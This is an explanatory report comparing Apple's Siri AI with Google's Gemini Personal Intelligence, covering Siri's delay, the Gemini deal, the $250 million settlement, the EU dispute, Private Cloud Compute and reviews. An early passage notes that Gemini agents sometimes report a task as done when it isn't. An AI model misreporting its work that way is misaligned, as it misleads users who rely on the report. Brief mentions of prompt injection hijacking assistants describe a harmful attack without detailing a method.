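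Singh tried the Android version in November, and it did well on simple errands. Gemini compared Uber fares to the airport and confirmed that there was no surge pricing. It also added groceries to a basket and repeated a coffee order from a few weeks earlier, after some back-and-forth. Each time, it left the final payment to him. He had also used Spark for some time to answer emails and edit spreadsheets, and wrote that it worked "absolutely perfectly" with Google's own services. Like Peters, he described a handful of tasks and did not report how many attempts failed.

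The closest thing to an error rate comes from tests on Ye and colleagues' simulated phone and MyPCBench's simulated computer, where the best models completed little more than half of the tasks. Both tests used harder requests than reordering a coffee, and neither used Google's own agent.

Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists typical mistakes, such as putting the wrong quantity in a cart, forgetting an item, or handing over a step that Gemini could have done itself. The most serious mistake it lists is reporting that a task is done when it isn't. A user can spot a wrong quantity at checkout, but a traveler who is wrongly told that Gemini has notified the hotel of a late arrival has no reason to call, and may arrive to find that nobody was expecting them.

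## Why did Apple's personalized Siri arrive later?

In June 2024, 19 months before Google launched Personal Intelligence, Apple demonstrated a version of Siri that could combine facts from a user's email and messages. Apple released its version, Siri AI, on September 14, 2026, eight months after Google's launch. Apple says it had an earlier version working in 2025 but chose to rebuild Siri instead of releasing it. Siri AI is now available to people with a supported device, language and region. It is still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and Apple does not offer it in China.

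### The promise

In the demonstration at Apple's annual developer conference, a user asked about their mother's flight and lunch plans. Siri checked flight details from Mail against live data, found the lunch plans in Messages and plotted a route in Maps. Apple said at the time that these abilities would arrive within a year, according to *Apple explains personalized Siri delay* (2025).

Apple then advertised the new Siri with the iPhone 16, launched in September 2024. On March 7, 2025, it announced a delay. MacTech's *Apple to pay $250 million to settle class action lawsuit over delayed* (2026) calls the delay indefinite, though Apple said it expected to release the features "in the coming year". MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026) notes that Apple also withdrew its ads, which had been running for several months.

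Apple changed Siri's leadership the same month. *Why Apple made changes to Siri leadership* (Nusca, 2025) cited a Bloomberg report that chief executive Tim Cook had lost confidence in John Giannandrea, the head of AI. Cook put Mike Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset, in charge of Siri. *Siri Management Team Gets Overhaul After Apple Intelligence Failure* (MacRumors, 2025) reported that by late April Rockwell was replacing Siri managers with people from the headset's software group. The new Siri still wasn't ready at the June 2025 conference, a year after the demonstration, and an analyst quoted in Fortune (2025) called the silence about it "deafening".

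### Did the first version work?

Apple and outside reporters disagree about what existed in June 2024. MacRumors' *Report Reveals Internal Chaos Behind Apple's Siri Failure* (2025) summarized an investigation that found Apple's demonstration "effectively fictitious". According to the investigation, members of the Siri team had never seen working versions of what Apple showed, and only the colored ribbon that pulses around the edge of the screen ran on test devices. Apple had previously shown only features that already worked on such devices.

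Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, rejected this account in interviews in June 2025. He said that Apple had filmed working software, but that its first architecture could not reach the quality customers needed. The two accounts could both be true, since a prototype might handle one prepared set of emails on camera even if most of the team had never seen it run. Such a prototype would still be a poor basis for promising the feature to the public within a year.

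Rockwell explained the delay more fully to reporters in June 2026, and 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* quotes him at length. He said that "last year" Apple had a working version that added tool calls (requests to other programs) to the original Siri, but Apple felt that this version didn't deliver the experience it wanted. Apple also had a more ambitious design, he said, so it chose that design and rebuilt Siri "from the ground up" on new language models.

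Rockwell was describing 2025, so his account doesn't establish what worked in June 2024. He also attributed the decision to ambition, whereas Federighi had attributed it to quality. Federighi's explanation better fits Bloomberg's March 2025 report that a senior Siri manager had told staff the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time.

The airport request shows how Siri could end up in that range even if every part worked fairly well. Siri has to find the flight, check its status, find the lunch plans and plot the route. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole request succeeds 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The request succeeds 81% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and 96% of the time if each step is 99% reliable.

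TechRadar's *'We tore it to the ground'* (2026) questioned whether Rockwell's explanation was satisfying, because a company with Apple's experience should arguably have known what a true AI assistant required. That is a fair criticism of Apple's promise, but the engineering was hard for everyone. In phone-assistant tests that Ye and colleagues published two years after Apple's demonstration, the best model completed little more than half of the tasks. Apple was about 15 months late by its own schedule. If it had been on time, it would have beaten Google by at least half a year.

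### What Google supplied

Google and Apple jointly announced a multi-year agreement on January 12, 2026, two days before Google launched Personal Intelligence (Google, 2026). Apple would base its next language models, called Apple Foundation Models, on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. The companies expected these models to help run a more personalized Siri that year. Apple had concluded that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for its models.

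A developer can base one model on another by copying the existing model's parameters and training them further, or by training a new model on the existing model's answers to many questions. The joint statement does not specify which method Apple would use. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Gemini models in training the ones that run Siri AI, which could describe either method.

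The companies also said that Apple's AI features would keep running on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system, which handles requests without storing personal data or showing it to Apple. Google does not get Apple users' data under the agreement, according to AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data in new Siri* (2026).

The price and the size of the model come from press reports, and neither company appears to have confirmed them. The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* (2026) mentions earlier reports that Apple could pay about $1 billion a year. Daring Fireball (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Apple declined to comment on the terms. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to use a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters.

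If the second figure, 1.2 trillion parameters, is right, it can only describe a model that runs on a server. Even with heavy compression, at half a byte per parameter, a model that size would take up 600 gigabytes. Apple's support page for the new software lists at most 14 gigabytes of storage for all its AI features on an iPhone, so the models that run on the phone must be far smaller.

### Why Siri did not gain Personal Intelligence

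Besides a Gemini model, Personal Intelligence needs Google's engine for searching a user's apps, a Google account with data in it, and the user's permission to connect the two. Apple's agreement with Google covers models and cloud technology, and neither company has said that it gives Siri any of the other parts.

Gemini found Woodward's license plate number in a picture in Google Photos. Siri AI searches Spotlight, an index on the user's device, so it might find the same picture if it were in Apple's Photos app. It could not find a picture stored only in Google Photos unless Google made its iPhone app's contents available to Spotlight, which Apple invites outside developers to do. In countries where Google offers Personal Intelligence, iPhone owners can use it by installing the Gemini app.

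### The release

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on June 8 and opened it to developers the same day. Its examples were close to what it had promised two years earlier. A user could ask for a restaurant a friend had recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number from an old email. Apple also added features that were not in the airport demonstration, including a separate Siri app that keeps past conversations.

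Apple released the new Siri to the public on September 14 in English only. French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish were due in October, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Siri AI launches in English this month*, and Apple announced additional languages in its *Newsroom* on October 26. Apple's other AI features work in 16 languages, so speakers of German and Italian, among others, are presumably still waiting for the new Siri.

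Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and later models, and iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or newer. Some other devices, such as recent Apple Watches paired with a suitable iPhone, can use it too. Most iPhone 16 owners therefore got what the 2024 ads had promised about two years after the phone went on sale. They did not get Siri's more expressive voices or improved dictation, which need a larger model that runs only on newer phones, starting with the iPhone Air and iPhone 17 Pro.

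Apple still labeled Siri AI a beta in November. BGR's *iOS 27 Release Date* noted in September that Apple had given no date for a final version. Apple also sets daily limits on requests that use its server models, and plans to sell additional use. It said at its September event that most paid iCloud+ storage plans would include higher limits.

Apple excludes less of Europe than Google does. Apple lists only the 27 EU member states as excluded, so an iPhone owner in London or Zurich should be able to use Siri AI. Google doesn't offer Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app in either city. Apple says it is still working through regulatory requirements in China.

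### The $250 million settlement

American buyers sued Apple, alleging that it had sold them phones by advertising AI features that did not yet exist (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle the class action, without admitting fault.

The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 16 or iPhone 15 Pro between June 10, 2024, the day of the demonstration, and March 2025. According to The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m*, about 36 million owners qualify and can expect $25 to $95 per device.

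Those amounts are possible only if most owners never claim. If 36 million people with one phone each split $250 million equally, each would get about $7. The money would run out after 10 million claims (28% of those owners) at $25 per phone, or after 2.6 million (7%) at $95. Lawyers' fees would lower these numbers if they come out of the same fund.

AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple's $250 Million Settlement* reports that buyers have about three months to file a claim and that the settlement still needs a judge's final approval. 9to5Mac reports that the final hearing is on September 29, 2027, and that payments will come at least 60 days later. If that schedule holds, nobody will be paid before late November 2027, more than a year after Siri AI arrived.

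The buyers complained about what Apple led them to expect when they paid for their phones, and the release of Siri AI doesn't change that. In a separate shareholder case, Eric Tucker sued Apple in June 2025, alleging that false statements about Siri had hurt the share price. Apple was still trying to have that case dismissed in May 2026.

### Why iPhones in the EU do not have it

The dispute in Europe concerns a Digital Markets Act requirement that is separate from the rule on combining data. Apple must let other companies' products use the same iPhone and iPad operating system features as its own products, free of charge. If Siri AI can read a user's messages and operate other apps, rival assistants must be able to do so too.

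The rule does not cover the Mac or the Vision Pro, because the European Commission has not designated their operating systems, so Apple offers Siri AI on both in the EU. EU privacy law is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Siri AI can search a person's email and photos on a Mac too. Apple's press release listed the Apple Watch among the devices that get Siri AI in the EU, but a more detailed notice from the same day excluded it, because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI.

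Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argued that regulators wanted it to give any AI system almost unlimited access to a user's device, so that a rival assistant could read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing control. Apple pointed out that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to release Siri AI in the EU and then introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. The Commission refused this plan and, according to Apple, every other proposal the company made.

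The Commission blames Apple. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards, and instead asked to be exempted from its obligations for at least 18 months. He compared the Commission to a police officer who can't excuse a driver from the speed limit, according to Associated Press' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). The Commission also told Neowin in a written statement that the act does not prohibit Apple from launching Siri AI, as reported in *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU*.

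MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026) found that the Commission's statement appeared to somewhat contradict Apple's account. But Apple's "gradual" introduction and the Commission's "exemption" probably refer to the same 18 months. During that time, someone in Dublin could ask Siri AI to find a hotel booking and email the hotel, while a competing assistant on the same phone might be unable to do either. Regnier objected that rivals would not have an equal chance of being chosen. Many people would have settled on Siri by the time rivals caught up.

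Apple's security concern is real, because prompt injection threatens any assistant that reads email, and allowing many companies' assistants would give attackers more targets. However, the act lets Apple take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its operating system, so it doesn't have to grant access without safeguards. An intermediary might qualify as such a measure, but Apple has not published the design, so outsiders can't tell whether it would protect users or mainly hold back competitors.

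Apple's request for 18 months is harder to defend. Apple (2025) complained in September 2025 that it could not legally offer certain features in the EU until it had brought them to other companies' products. It therefore understood the rule more than eight months before it announced Siri AI, and could have developed the intermediary alongside Siri AI. Apple's one good counterargument is that the Commission gave Google almost a year to open Android to rival assistants, and Gemini was already on those phones.

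The tone has improved since June. Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* reported on July 1 that Cook had spoken with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, and that work was continuing. Both sides have reasons to compromise, since Europe provides nearly 27% of Apple's sales and the Commission presumably doesn't want Europeans to blame its rules for a missing feature. But they still disagreed when Apple confirmed the release date in September, and Apple does not appear to have announced a date for EU iPhones and iPads since.

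## How does Apple's Siri AI differ from Gemini in using personal data?

Siri AI searches an index of personal data on the user's device, while Gemini searches data that Google holds on its servers. As a result, Siri AI can find a text message that Gemini can't, and Gemini can use years of Search and YouTube history that Apple doesn't have. Google also trains its models on Gemini chats, whereas Apple says it does not train on what people ask Siri. Nobody appears to have published a sound test of which assistant gets more personal facts right.

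Apple's example of a restaurant recommendation in a friend's message shows the difference. Suppose a friend named Maya texts, "You'd love Casa Verde. Get the mushroom rice." Three weeks later, the user asks which restaurant Maya recommended and whether it is open on Saturday, and asks the assistant to add lunch there to the calendar.

### How Siri AI handles the request

Software called the system orchestrator coordinates Siri's work. According to Apple, as quoted by 9to5Mac, it can search the Spotlight index for personal content, check what is on the screen, and access actions inside apps through the App Toolbox. The index and the toolbox both work entirely on the device.

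A search for "restaurant" or "recommended" would miss Maya's text, which contains neither word. Apple calls the index "semantic", which suggests that it matches by meaning, perhaps by comparing embeddings as in dense retrieval. MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026) reported that Apple rebuilt the index for the new Siri, which can search emails, messages, photos and files.

A language model then has to read the text and pick out the name. Apple has two models that run on devices, AFM 3 Core with 3 billion parameters and AFM 3 Core Advanced with 20 billion. The larger model doesn't fit in a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps it in flash storage. For each prompt, a small part of the model selects the groups of parameters that suit the request, and the phone loads only those, so between 1 and 4 billion are active at a time. At half a byte per parameter, the full model would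 take up 10 gigabytes of storage, but its active parameters would need at most 2 gigabytes of memory.

Newer iPhones use the AFM 3 Core Advanced model for better voices and dictation, so they won't necessarily be better at finding Maya's text.

Siri has to look up Saturday's opening hours online, so the restaurant's name presumably leaves the phone even if an on-device model does everything else. Siri can then use the App Toolbox to add lunch to the calendar.

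### What leaves the phone

If a request is too hard for the models on the phone, Siri sends it to Private Cloud Compute with some of the personal data it has found. Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (2026) describes this data as a subset of what the phone has processed locally. For example, Siri might send Maya's text without the rest of the user's messages. But if the search returns five of Maya's texts and only one is about the restaurant, Siri may send the other four too.

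Apple runs two language models on servers. AFM 3 Cloud, which the company calls its "workhorse", runs on Apple's own chips. AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles the most demanding requests, such as complex reasoning, and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. Apple writes that it optimized Cloud Pro for Nvidia's chips, although Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* described the model as custom-built for Apple hardware.

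The restaurant request needs a message search, a web search and a calendar entry, so either server model might handle it. Users can't choose the model, and Siri doesn't show which one answered, as TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* noted.

Apple promises not to keep the data that Siri sends there, but the conversation stays in the Siri app, which syncs it between the user's devices through iCloud. Users can keep old conversations for 30 days, a year or forever, according to *iOS 27 Review* (Moren, 2026). Siri's answer about Casa Verde could therefore remain in the app after the user deletes Maya's text. However, Apple says it doesn't train its foundation models on private personal data or on people's interactions with its products, so the answer shouldn't be used for training.

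### What outside experts can verify

Users normally have to take a company's word for what happens on its servers. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that outsiders can check some of its promises. It publishes the server software, and a public log lists a fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the software. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.

Before the phone sends Maya's text, the server must provide a signed statement, called an attestation, proving which software it is running. The phone can check the attestation against the public log, as Converge Digest explains, and it trusts only software Apple has approved. If someone installed an unapproved version that saved requests, its fingerprint would not match and the phone should refuse to send anything. If Apple approved such a version and added it to the log, researchers could find the change in the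 published software. Google has not described an equivalent check for Personal Intelligence.

An attestation identifies the software but doesn't prove that it has no flaws. It also doesn't stop Siri from misreading Maya's text or following a hostile instruction hidden in someone else's message.

The checks are harder when a request runs on Google's servers, because Apple neither owns the data centers nor designed the chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the extra protections. Intel and Nvidia chips isolate the work in a confidential virtual machine, which should keep even the server's operator from reading it. Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system. Apple can add entries but can't change or remove them, which makes it hard for anyone to add a tampered machine unnoticed. For components that could leak personal data, hardware from at least two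 independent vendors has to verify the software, so compromising one vendor would not be enough to make the phone accept tampered software.

If this works as designed, Google can't read Maya's text, even though it runs the machines. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two senior engineers at Google, wrote that the platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency. Google helped build the platform, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

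Outsiders may not yet have everything they need for those tests. In June, Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. It also promised an updated security guide and details of its research program later in the year, but it does not appear to have announced either by early December. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved or how much capacity Apple had. Apple also still runs Private Cloud Compute on its own servers, where it launched in 2024, so researchers have had much longer to examine that version.

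### The same request in Gemini

Gemini can't search for Maya's text because text messages are not among the four groups of data that Personal Intelligence uses. If she had emailed the recommendation to the user's Gmail address, Gemini could find it.

Gemini might also find the restaurant indirectly. The name may be in the user's Search history if they looked up Casa Verde after reading the text, and it is in Google Maps if they saved it there. Neither record mentions Maya, so Gemini would have to guess that she recommended this restaurant. If the user had looked up four restaurants that week, Gemini could easily pick the wrong one.

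On an Android phone, Gemini can also read the screen and combine its contents with Personal Intelligence, according to *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most* (Singh, 2026). The user could open Maya's message and ask whether the restaurant is open on Saturday, but they would have to find the message first, which was the hard part of the request.

Other requests suit Gemini better. Someone who wants to find a pasta video they watched last month can ask Gemini, which has their YouTube history. Gemini also works in a browser on a Windows laptop, while Siri AI works only on Apple's devices.

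This table compares the two assistants in early December 2026:

| | Siri AI | Gemini with Personal Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Messages, Mail, calendar, photos, files, and other apps that feed Spotlight | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Google Photos, YouTube and Search history, saved Maps data, Wallet |
| Where the data is indexed | On the device | Google has not published the details |
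| Where the model runs | On the device, on Apple's servers or in Google Cloud | On Google's servers |
| Retention | Servers keep nothing; the Siri app keeps conversations for 30 days, a year or forever | 18 months by default for chats; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |
| Training | Apple says it does not use private data or interactions | Google uses chats, including excerpts and summaries of personal data |
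| Other companies' apps | Apps whose developers add support | Partner apps, which vary by region; websites in Chrome; some Android apps |
| Awareness of the screen | Yes | Yes, on Android |
| Actions | Drafts messages, adds calendar events and uses supported apps | Through Tasks, also buys things and, in most US states, phones businesses |
| Devices | Recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, Vision Pro, and some Apple Watches | Web, Android and iPhone |
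| Price | No subscription, but daily limits on server requests | Free in the United States; Google promised free access elsewhere in April |
| Excluded regions | China; the EU on iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch | The EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria |

The training row probably matters most to someone worried about privacy, because Apple, unlike Google, offers personal answers without requiring people to let it train on their chats.

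### Apps from other companies

Both assistants need other developers to cooperate. If Maya had sent her recommendation in WhatsApp, Siri could search for it only if WhatsApp made its messages available to Spotlight. Developers who want Siri to act inside their apps have to describe the apps' actions through Apple's App Intents framework.

Singh, who lives in India, found that this already worked well with apps he uses every day. Siri AI could read, add and manage his tasks in TickTick, a to-do app, and he didn't have to name the app in each request. It also added groceries to his cart in Blinkit, a delivery service. When he asked Gemini to add a task to TickTick, it put the task in Google Tasks without checking first.

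Singh's result depends partly on where he lives. Gemini's partners in North America include Instacart for groceries and Zillow for rental home tours, which were no use to him, and he acknowledges that someone there might have the opposite experience. He also credits Apple with pushing developers harder. Apple can promote apps in the App Store if they meet its requirements, and its Indian team worked directly with local companies.

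Siri AI still seems weaker than Gemini at longer tasks. In July, MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* described asking the beta to get the latest screenshot from Photos and put a picture of a phone frame around it. Siri chose an older screenshot and couldn't do the two actions in sequence. In the restaurant example, Siri might find Casa Verde and draft an email to Maya, while Gemini's Tasks mode could phone the restaurant and book a table.

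### Reviews of the released Siri AI

Moren published his review on release day, after months of using the beta. In a test much like the restaurant request, Siri correctly told him the date of a pool party his wife had texted him about and who would be there. One guest's name was ambiguous, and Siri identified the guest because the name appeared near their partner's. This was a reasonable inference, though names that appear together in a message don't always belong to a couple.

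He also asked Siri to add a flight to his calendar from a web page he was viewing. While driving, he had it find an old episode of a podcast he didn't subscribe to, without knowing the title. He was impressed by both, but warned that Siri AI misunderstands requests and invents facts, as other chatbots do. For example, when he asked how far away a skyscraper on the horizon was, Siri plotted directions to it.

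The largest set of requests came from technology writer David Pogue, who tried 125 on the released version and was impressed, according to *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026). Such a list is better evidence of Siri's range than of how reliably it handles any one request.

Viticci (2026), in the MacStories review *iOS and iPadOS 27*, was more critical of the models. He thought no other company could match three of Siri AI's advantages: it is built into the device, has information about the user, and can act in the apps they already use. Although he called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air", he found its models "subpar compared to the competition" and couldn't see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions.

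He has high standards because his own work depends on AI agents. Apple's published ratings don't contradict his assessment. In side-by-side comparisons, Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%. That is a large improvement, but the ratings don't compare AFM 3 Cloud with Gemini or ChatGPT, and they don't measure accuracy on personal facts.

A weaker model may not hurt Siri much on the restaurant request, because even a small model should be able to pick out "Casa Verde" once Siri has found Maya's text. Inferring which restaurants a user likes from years of receipts is much harder, and on that task Gemini's stronger models could more than make up for not having access to the user's text messages.

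In July, Viticci wrote in his column that personal context had "literally never worked" for him in the beta. Siri reliably found recent texts but was less reliable with older ones. He asked when the MacStories team had taken time off the previous summer, and Siri missed the email with the dates. An answer about a trip was out of date, and the panel that should have listed the source emails was empty. By September, he counted personal context among Siri AI's advantages, which suggests it had improved.

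Other people who tested the beta had better results. Cult of Mac repeated Apple's three biggest demonstrations with the reviewer's own data, and nearly all the tests worked as well as Apple's. *The New Siri AI* rated Siri AI "solid" on personal context and stronger on general knowledge. The reviewers' disagreement suggests that results vary a lot between users, as they did in the memory tests by Huang and colleagues. It doesn't show how often Siri AI fails, because the reviewers used different data and perhaps different versions of the beta.

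### Direct comparisons with Gemini

Android Authority made the comparison closest to the restaurant request. Its reviewer, who spent about 48 hours with Siri AI in June, asked both assistants to find a restaurant someone had recommended by text, check its weekend hours and arrange lunch. Siri found the text, confirmed that the restaurant would be open and drafted an email ready to send.

Gemini couldn't find the text message, even though he had turned on its Messages extension. It also failed to find a test invitation he had sent by email. It got the opening hours right, but wrote the reply to the friend in the chat instead of drafting an email. The task took five minutes with Gemini, compared with a single request to Siri.

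He also asked both to plan his day. Siri found overdue tasks in an email from the project management service Asana and reminded him to reply about an upcoming event for watch collectors. Gemini found nothing in his connected inbox, despite several attempts.

Gemini's failure to find the text fits what Google says about its data sources. Its failure to find any relevant email is more surprising, since other testers got it to find messages and addresses in Gmail. A faulty connection is a plausible cause, but one result counts against it. When he asked for an article in his own voice, Gemini came slightly closer to his style, which he attributed to the years of writing it could draw on in Gmail and Drive. He didn't establish whether Gemini had read any of it.

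The two assistants did about equally well with an email that was already on the screen. Both summarized it and could create a calendar entry from it. This suggests that Siri's main advantage in these tests was finding personal data, not understanding it.

TechRadar's reviewer gave the two assistants the same prompts over several weeks but didn't score the answers. He preferred Siri's simplicity, although he found the Gemini app had more tools and settings. Singh tested the released version, but mostly compared which apps each assistant could use.

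None of these is a sound test of accuracy. A researcher would need to load the same emails, photos and calendar entries into both systems and ask questions with known answers. The results should also be reported separately for data that both systems can search and data that only one can reach, such as Apple's Messages. Otherwise, a test with many questions about texts would favor Siri, and one with many about YouTube would favor Gemini.

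A handful of questions would not be enough to compare the two. Suppose Siri answered 80% of 20 questions correctly and Gemini answered 70% of another 20. The ten-point gap would have a margin of error of about 27 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 150 questions each, the margin would be just under ten points.

### What owning the data adds

ChatGPT can search Gmail and other services through connectors, which are links that the user authorizes, so an AI company doesn't need to own a mailbox to answer questions about it. In Viticci's July test, ChatGPT Work, a version for longer tasks, took one minute to find the weeks that his team had taken off, after Siri AI had missed the right email. Apple's control of the phone evidently didn't guarantee a better search, but ownership does let Apple and Google control access. A connector can return only what the other company makes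 available, which may be less than that company's own product gets. Viticci gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which has to use an older framework to work with Apple's Reminders app on an iPhone, while Siri AI can use newer features to fetch tasks from particular sections of a list. Google similarly doesn't need another company's permission to use a person's Search and YouTube history in Gemini.
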